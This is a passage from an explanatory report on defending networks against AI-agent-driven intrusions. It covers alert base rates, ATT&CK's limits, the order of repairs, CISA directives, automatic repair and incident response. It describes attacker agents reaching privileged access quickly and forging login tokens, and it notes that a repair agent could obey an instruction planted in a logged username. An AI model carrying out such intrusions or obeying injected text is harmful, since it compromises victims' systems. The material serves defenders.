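The files also revealed attacks on two other companies, and Perplexity warned both the same day. At one, the agent found a working login token in the deleted history of a code repository and took control of a customer's workspace. At the other, it logged in to a management interface exposed on a demonstration system and installed a program that contacted the attacker about 1,000 times in 15 hours, or roughly once a minute. An owner who reviews outgoing traffic could notice such a regular connection without knowing whether a person or an agent had set it up.

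Nearly all of this comes from Perplexity, which sells the platform that raised the alarm. The company warns that the agent's notes may overstate its success at the other two firms. The platform raised the alarm during the large sweep, several days after the attacker had started. The case is therefore better evidence that Perplexity could detect the sweep than that it could detect the quiet probing before it.

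### Noisy but quick

The FBI warns that the agent framework ARTEX produces "forensically noisy traffic" that may set off alerts, and Google reports that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". But the FBI adds that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours, leaving defenders little time to coordinate a response.

An organisation can easily take three hours to respond to an attack. Suppose an alarm sounds ten minutes into the attack and waits in a queue for an hour. If an analyst then spends 45 minutes investigating it and another hour reaching somebody with the authority to disconnect the firewall, two hours and 55 minutes have passed. On a weekend, as at Hugging Face, it could take much longer. An attack's noise therefore helps mainly organisations that have already decided who, or what software, may cut a connection at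 once.

Agents may also be less noisy than these reports suggest, because quiet ones are less likely to be discovered. Noise helps only if the owner has a system that can detect it, and the basic alerting system in AISI's cloud test failed to.

Google expects agents to become stealthier as models and frameworks improve. Alarms triggered by bursts of activity would then catch fewer agents. These alarms already do little against patient human intruders.

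### What the catalogue of techniques leaves out

Security teams often describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Each technique, such as using a valid account or copying a system's stored passwords, has an identifier. Teams label their alerts with these identifiers and use them to look for gaps in monitoring.

The ATT&CK catalogue describes an intruder's actions but not how the intruder chose them. Suppose a person logs in to a firewall, copies its configuration, tries the passwords in it on other systems and downloads a database, all over three weeks. An agent does the same in 40 minutes, choosing each step from the result of the last. Both attacks would be recorded under the same ATT&CK identifiers. The FBI's notice maps ARTEX's activity to ATT&CK, and most of the techniques it lists could equally belong to a human intruder.

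In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested the ATT&CK catalogue on attackers' use of Anthropic's models. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and collected 13,873 observations of malicious activity. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no identifier for an AI system that runs a whole attack, changes its plan as it goes or acts without a person's involvement.

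Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with Anthropic's risk score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 used 30 techniques in its campaign with Claude Code, more than the median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 because the group had an agent connect the steps and carry them out.

That correlation is partly a result of the scoring, because Anthropic designed the score to include the model's contribution to the harm. A campaign run largely by an agent would therefore tend to score highly. The sample is also limited to banned users of one company's models. But the score doesn't affect the more basic point that a person or an agent can use the same techniques.

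Anthropic is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. A new identifier for autonomous orchestration would give investigators a common term, but it wouldn't by itself make agents easier to detect. A victim sees only the logins and requests an agent makes, not the instructions and choices that Anthropic can see. Even a model provider may see only part of a campaign, as in the attacks on Mexican agencies, which used models from two companies. For now, a security team can record the time between techniques and what the intruder changed after each failure, along with the existing ATT&CK identifiers.

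Much of attackers' use of AI leaves no trace that victims could detect. If a person writes a script with a model's help and then runs it, the victim's logs show the script but not the model's part in writing it. Guru and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the accounts they studied used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5 per cent used it to move between machines in a victim's network.

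### Ten million sessions

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose an organisation records 10 million sessions, 100 of them run by agents, and its detector flags 95 per cent of the agents' sessions and 0.1 per cent of the others. It would raise 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Few real detectors would be this accurate.

The detector flags 95 of the 100 agent sessions. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. The probability that a flagged session really belongs to an agent is therefore

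95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0094,

or less than 1 per cent. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms would take about 840 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one session in 105,000.

Agents may be even rarer. At the rate seen on Palisade's decoys, 10 million interactions would include about eight potential agents, and only about 0.08 per cent of the alarms would be real. The share could be higher on a company's network in late 2026, but nobody has published a good estimate.

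A second signal helps if it seldom occurs in ordinary sessions. One option is a decoy that nobody has a reason to contact, such as a fake switch. Another is a change to a device's configuration that nobody approved. Suppose 40 per cent of agent sessions touch the decoy, compared with one in 10,000 other sessions. Suppose also that 20 per cent of agent sessions coincide with an unapproved change, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. If all the signals are independent within each group, the results are:

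| Sessions to investigate first | By agents | By others | Share by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Alarm and unapproved change | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Alarm and decoy hit | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Alarm and either of these | 49 | 11 | 82% |

The last rule cuts the work from 10,095 cases to about 60, which would take around five hours, but it also leaves out 46 of the 95 agent sessions that the detector found. Reviewers should therefore use the second signal to choose which alarms to investigate at once, and leave the others for a slower review.

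The 97 per cent share for agents depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because a script that contacts every address it can find may both set off the alarm and hit the decoy. If 1 per cent of the falsely flagged sessions also hit the decoy, there would be 100 of them beside the 38 agent sessions, and the agents' share would fall to 28 per cent. A decoy on the management network avoids much of this problem because ordinary internet scans can't reach it. Anything that contacts a fake switch there gives the owner a reason to act straight away, even if it turns out to be a person or a script.

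## Which gaps to close first, and what to do after an intrusion

An audit usually turns up more gaps than anyone can close in a day. It makes sense to start with repairs that keep out many intruders with little work, and to postpone those that need new equipment or long testing. If there are signs that an intruder is already inside, saving the evidence comes before any repair.

### An order of repair

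This order suits an organisation that runs its own firewalls and some cloud services.

| Repair | Main cost | What it can break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take management interfaces off the internet | Usually a few hours' work | Remote administration | Scan from outside |
| 2. Require a second factor | A key or app for each person, and calls for help | Programs that log in by themselves | Try a password alone on every login route |
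| 3. Replace default and shared passwords | Staff time for each device | Backup and monitoring jobs that use the old password | Try the old password on every device |
| 4. Separate management traffic | Weeks of planning, sometimes new equipment | Monitoring, backups and emergency access | Try to reach each interface from an office computer |
| 5. Remove unsupported devices | Replacements and a planned outage | Old systems that depend on them | Scan again and compare the results with makers' support dates |
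| 6. Narrow cloud roles | Time to learn what each program uses | Jobs that run rarely, such as a yearly report | Try a forbidden action, then run the rare jobs |
| 7. Send logs off the device | A log server and storage | Little, unless the logs fill a slow link | Make a harmless change and look for it on the server |

The first gap to close is a management interface exposed to the internet, because closing it keeps strangers from trying passwords or exploiting flaws in the login page, including flaws that nobody has reported yet. CISA accepts a firewall rule, an internal address or a separate virtual network as removal from the internet. AWS suggests having administrators connect through a bastion host, a well-protected computer that is the only way in. The main danger is that administrators lock themselves out, so they should test the new route before closing the old one.

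In its 2023 order, CISA prefers another solution, a separate access control that checks each user before any traffic reaches the interface. The check should run on a different machine, because a flaw in the interface could let an intruder skip a check on the device itself. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* describes such a flaw from September 2026. An outsider could bypass the web management interface of Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls who may join a network, and run commands with full control.

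A VPN gateway has to face the internet, so its owner can't hide the login page in the same way. A second factor protects the gateway when a password leaks, and CISA's FortiBleed alert asks for one that resists phishing, such as a hardware key. A fake login page can pass a typed code to the real one within seconds, but a hardware key won't respond to the fake page.

Passwords come third because somebody has to change them device by device, while the first two repairs protect many accounts at once. Accounts that programs use can't have a second factor, so their passwords should be changed before the others. AWS also tells owners to look for VPN passwords that staff reuse for their Windows accounts. Changing a VPN password does little good if the old one still opens a domain administrator's account.

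Separating management traffic takes longer, and mostly limits an intruder who is already inside. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks* reports that intruders broke into two internet-facing Cisco Expressway devices, which handle calls and meetings with people outside a company. Through one of them they reached two more on the internal network. The security company F6, which investigated, advised owners who couldn't install the patch to accept the relevant connections only from trusted Expressway devices. Writing a rule like that takes minutes, so an owner can start with a few such rules and build the full management network later.

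Replacing an unsupported device takes time and money, but one that faces the internet should get higher priority. If it has to stay for now, CISA's fact sheet advises running the last version the maker supported, which protects only against flaws known when that version came out. But when attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco firewalls in 2025, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the unsupported models and update the rest.

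A company that runs nearly everything in the cloud should narrow its roles much earlier than sixth. Logs come last because they don't keep anyone out, but sending them to another system is quick and an owner can start on the first day. In the Identity Services Engine case, intruders could alter or delete the evidence on the device, and Cisco told administrators to check logs stored outside it.

These repairs won't stop every attacker, though they were enough to make the operator of the 2026 FortiGate campaign look for easier targets.

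### Three ways of ranking gaps

Many organisations rank software flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw up to 10. A flaw's published score is the same wherever the affected device sits. A second method ranks flaws by exposure, starting with those on devices that outsiders can reach. A third ranks repairs by how many routes to valuable systems or data each would cut off.

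The three methods can give completely different answers. An intruder had two routes to the payroll at Alder, the fictional furniture company. Both relied on the leftover firewall rule and the backup account's excessive rights. The only difference was whether the intruder got the password from the old switch or from an emailed copy of its configuration. Suppose Alder also has a test server with a severe flaw but no connection to other networks, and a website hosted elsewhere with a moderate flaw.

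| Repair | CVSS score | Reachable from the internet | Routes to the payroll cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the test server | 9.8 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Patch the website | 5.3 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Correct the firewall rule | None | No | 2 of 2 |
| Turn off the switch's provisioning service | None | No | 1 of 2 |
| Limit the backup account | None | No | 2 of 2 |

The test server comes first if repairs are ranked by severity, the website if they are ranked by exposure, and the firewall rule and the backup account if they are ranked by number of routes. The repairs that matter most to the payroll have no CVSS score because they change settings rather than fix software flaws.

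Counting routes also has weaknesses. If Alder has 200 office computers, an analyst could count 200 routes through the same firewall rule or treat them as one. Three routes that each have a 1 per cent chance of working matter less than one with a 30 per cent chance. The count also leaves out anything the analyst doesn't know about, such as the emailed configuration. An owner will usually do best to close exposed gaps first, then use the route count to choose among the internal ones. CVSS scores are still useful for deciding which of two equally exposed flaws to patch first.

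US policy has moved away from prioritizing flaws by severity alone (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). In directive 26-04, issued in June, CISA (2026) told federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria: whether the device is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

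The automation criterion may become less useful because agents can carry out some attacks that used to need a skilled person at each step. More flaws could then qualify for the shortest deadline, until that deadline no longer separates urgent flaws from the rest.

Ranking flaws one at a time can also hide how attackers combine them. In October 2026, CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product, that intruders had exploited together with a third. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) gives the deadlines for the two as 2 November and 13 November. Counting attack routes would have grouped them as parts of one attack. The different deadlines may not have mattered, because Ivanti had already released fixes for all three flaws.

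### The US orders on exposed and unsupported devices

Two CISA directives address the gaps at the top and middle of the repair list. Both bind federal civilian agencies, and other organisations can follow them voluntarily.

Directive 23-02, from June 2023, gives an agency 14 days to deal with an exposed management interface. Its scope includes routers, switches, firewalls, VPN gateways, load balancers (which spread traffic among servers) and the interfaces for controlling servers remotely. An agency that can't meet the deadline has to send CISA a repair plan within the same 14 days. CISA scans for exposed interfaces but contacts an agency only if it finds one, so an agency that hears nothing can't tell how thoroughly CISA looked.

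The evidence of the directive's effect is encouraging but thin. Paganini reported that soon after the order, the company Censys found hundreds of exposed management interfaces across more than 50 federal bodies. CISA's *2023 Year In Review* credits this directive and an earlier one on device inventories with fixing "hundreds" of exposed interfaces. If CISA and Censys were counting the same things, that would be a large share of what Censys found. CISA doesn't say how many interfaces remained exposed, how long the repairs took or how many new ones appeared.

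Better figures exist for software flaws. According to The Record, CISA found that the part of agencies' attack surface that came from internet-facing flaws already under attack fell by 79 per cent from fiscal year 2022 to 2023. The share of such flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent. Deadlines backed by outside scans seem to work, although agencies might have improved anyway. A flaw with a ready patch may also be easier to fix than a setting that somebody depends on.

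Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, covers edge devices that their makers no longer support. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, describes the directive's five stages.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move devices off unsupported software where a supported version exists |
| 5 May 2026 | Report every device that appears on CISA's list of unsupported models |
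| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then, and extend the inventory to all other unsupported edge devices |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a process that keeps finding such devices and removes them before support ends |

The directive exempts operational technology and services bought through FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud products. It also excuses agencies from immediate updates that would interfere with essential work. Agencies bear most of the cost, and those with many old systems may have to replace much more than a few routers. CISA hasn't published its list, as Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) notes, so other organisations have to look up each maker's support dates themselves.

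It is too early to judge the results, because the first compulsory removals aren't due until February 2027. CISA calls the threat to these devices "substantial and constant", which is hard to reconcile with leaving some of them in place for 18 months. An agency can take an old router's management interface off the internet on the day it finds the router, even though replacing equipment across a whole government takes time.

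### How long a gap stays open

A simple model shows what such deadlines are worth. Let r be the rate at which outsiders find a particular gap, and t the number of days it stays open. If the rate is constant, the chance that somebody has found it is

1 − e^(−rt).

At a rate of 0.02 discoveries a day, or one every 50 days on average, the chance of discovery is 45 per cent over 30 days and 6 per cent over three. A second case assumes that agents raise the rate tenfold, to 0.2 a day. Both rates are illustrative, not measured.

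| Time the gap is open | Chance of discovery at 0.02 a day | At 0.2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.6% | 6% |
| 3 days | 6% | 45% |
| 14 days | 24% | 94% |
| 30 days | 45% | 99.8% |
| 365 days | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The risk depends only on the rate multiplied by how long the gap stays open. If the rate were ten times higher, the owner would have to close the gap in a tenth of the time, about seven hours instead of three days, to keep the risk at 6 per cent.

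An intruder can find a gap as soon as it opens, even if the owner hasn't noticed it. Suppose the owner audits every 30 days and repairs each gap three days after the audit. If a gap is equally likely to open at any point between audits, the chance that an intruder finds it before it is repaired averages about 29 per cent at the lower rate. If the owner checks daily and still takes three days to repair, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. For an organisation that audits monthly, checking more often is likely to help more than repairing faster.

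When a gap is old, the device's owner should look for an intruder as well as closing the gap. At the lower rate, for example, there is already a 70 per cent chance that somebody has found a management page that has been open for 60 days.

Real rates vary widely. Scanning programs contact every public address all day, so outsiders probably find an open management page much sooner than this model assumes, with or without agents. A tenfold increase is more plausible for gaps that take reading and judgement to recognise. Interest in a flaw can also jump the day someone publishes an exploit, which a constant rate can't represent. An outsider who finds an open page may still be kept out by a strong password.

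### Letting software make the repair

The best argument for automatic repair is that few organisations can find a gap, approve a change and make it within seven hours on a Sunday. For simple gaps, an ordinary program is enough. It could check every hour whether any management page is reachable from outside and, if one is, restore the approved firewall rule. An agent is more useful where the right repair depends on several settings or devices.

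Agents that repair networks also break them. The simulated tests by Protogeros and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often. For every 100 failed traffic properties that GPT-5.2 restored, it newly broke about 15 healthy ones:

8.6 / 57.8 ≈ 0.15.

The figure for Claude 4.5 Opus was about eight. In the later tests by Asadli and colleagues, feedback from Batfish cut GPT-5 mini's figure from about ten to three. An agent repairing a security gap usually wouldn't have the list of symptoms these models had.

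Whether a given risk of outage is acceptable depends on the cost of waiting. In an invented example, one discovery in ten leads to a break-in that costs $500,000, and a bad repair causes an outage that costs $50,000. At the lower discovery rate, leaving the gap open for three days until a person can deal with it costs an average of

0.058 × 0.1 × $500,000 ≈ $2,900.

Immediate automatic repair is cheaper than waiting if it causes such an outage less than 5.8 per cent of the time. At the tenfold rate, waiting costs about $22,600, and automatic repair is cheaper if it causes an outage less than 45 per cent of the time. A hospital, where an outage can injure people, would need very different figures.

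To lower the risk of outages, owners can set many routers to undo a change unless an administrator confirms it within a few minutes. This helps if the change has cut off the administrator. Owners can also have the repair program try a change in simulation, then on one device, and wait before making it on others. Making changes in stages matters most where devices share a template, because one wrong repair could disconnect all 400 branches at once.

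Attackers can exploit automatic defences too. If a program blocks every address that seems to send hostile traffic, an attacker who can forge a supplier's address may be able to get that supplier blocked. Such a program needs a list of addresses and services that it must not block without a person's approval.

A repair agent also needs an account that can change every firewall in the organisation, and an intruder who steals that account can open them all. The intruders behind Silent Train attacked central management systems for the same reason. Outsiders can also influence the text the agent reads. For instance, a device may record the username from a failed login, so an outsider could enter an instruction as the username, and the agent might obey it.

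Dividing the work is safer. An agent with read-only access examines the settings and proposes a change. A separate program without a language model applies the change only if its type, such as closing a management port, is on an approved list, and sends everything else to a person. The program's account should expire after each repair. This somewhat slows the repair of unusual gaps, but an agent is most likely to be wrong about those.

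Some evidence supports automatically blocking attacks in progress. The FBI notice describes ARTEX agents that tried several ways of moving to a victim's domain controllers, and endpoint protection software blocked them all. The notice doesn't say how often this happened. It also describes agents that listed the Windows computers lacking one company's endpoint protection, presumably to attack those instead. Most routers and firewalls can't run such software, so their owners have to rely more on limiting connections between these devices and the rest of the network.

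### The first hours after an intrusion

Restarting a router erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. The security company Rapid7, quoted by Help Net Security in the Ivanti case, advises owners to preserve memory and logs where possible before restarting or resetting a device. Owners should also save the running configuration and the list of open sessions. CISA's 2025 order on Cisco firewalls required agencies to collect evidence, assess whether anyone had broken in, and update the devices.

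Containment means cutting the intruder off from the device and everything behind it. If data is leaving, the owner shouldn't wait for a perfect copy of the evidence. Disconnecting the network cables while leaving the power on stops the theft and usually preserves the memory. The office may lose its internet connection, so a spare firewall with a clean configuration is well worth its cost. The owner should also examine neighbouring devices before deciding how much to isolate, because the Expressway intruders had already moved from the edge to the internal network. If several devices are compromised, the owner should isolate them at the same time, because an intruder who loses one may quickly hide on another.

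The next step is to compare the device's configuration and software with a trusted copy. A clean result does not rule out an intrusion. The security company Volexity found that Ivanti's own Integrity Checker Tool missed the intruders' activity. An intruder with full control of a device may be able to mislead a check that runs on it, so investigators should also examine a copy of the device's storage on another machine and compare its logs with those on the central server.

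If an intruder had full control, the owner should rebuild the device rather than try to remove each change by hand. That means erasing it, installing software obtained directly from the maker, and loading a configuration saved before the intrusion began. A recent backup may contain an account the intruder created. If the date of entry is unknown, someone has to read the old configuration line by line or write a new one from the baseline. If the intruder altered the firmware, replacing the hardware may be the only safe choice. The owner also has to close the original gap before reconnecting the device, or the intruder can use it again.

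### Why a new password is not enough

Changing a device's password does not lock out an intruder who has another way in, such as an open session, a planted account, a login key or a tunnel. An intruder who still controls the device can also capture the new password as the administrator types it. Owners should therefore change the device's passwords after the rebuild, from a computer they trust. If a stolen password also opens other systems, they should change it on those systems at once.

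The replacement has to cover everything that the device stored and everything that an intruder could have read in passing traffic.

| What the intruder may have | What it allows | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator and VPN passwords | Logins here and wherever someone reused them | Replace them everywhere |
| Session cookies | Access without a password or second factor | End all sessions |
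| The device's directory account | Access to the login server | Change its password and reduce its rights |
| Keys for VPN links with partners | Posing as one end of the link | Agree new keys with each partner |
| The private key of the device's certificate | A convincing imitation of its login page | Issue a new key and revoke the old certificate |
| SNMP strings and login-server secrets | Reading devices' state or decrypting recorded logins | Replace them on both devices and servers |
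| Cloud keys and tokens | Access from anywhere | Revoke them and issue narrower ones |
| Staff passwords that crossed the device unencrypted | Logins to email and other services | Replace them and encrypt the connection |

An organization whose FortiGate configuration is stolen can easily forget to warn its partners. AWS says these configurations include the settings for VPN links to other sites, some of which may belong to another company. That company needs to know about the theft before someone uses the key for its VPN link.

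Some keys let an intruder create new logins. The FBI describes ARTEX agents that were able to forge an administrator's login token because the victim hadn't replaced its authentication keys. Agents also stole the key that a Windows domain uses to sign its login tickets. Whoever holds that key can issue a ticket in any employee's name, even after employees change their passwords. The owner has to replace the key twice, with a pause in between, because Windows keeps accepting the previous key.

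Stolen credentials can resurface months later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fortinet thinks this happened in FortiBleed. Owners can make late attempts easier to spot if they disable old accounts rather than delete them, and set an alarm for any attempt to use them. If somebody tries a disabled account in October with a password that was on the firewall in March, the file stolen from the firewall is still in use, and any credential in it that the owner overlooked is at risk.
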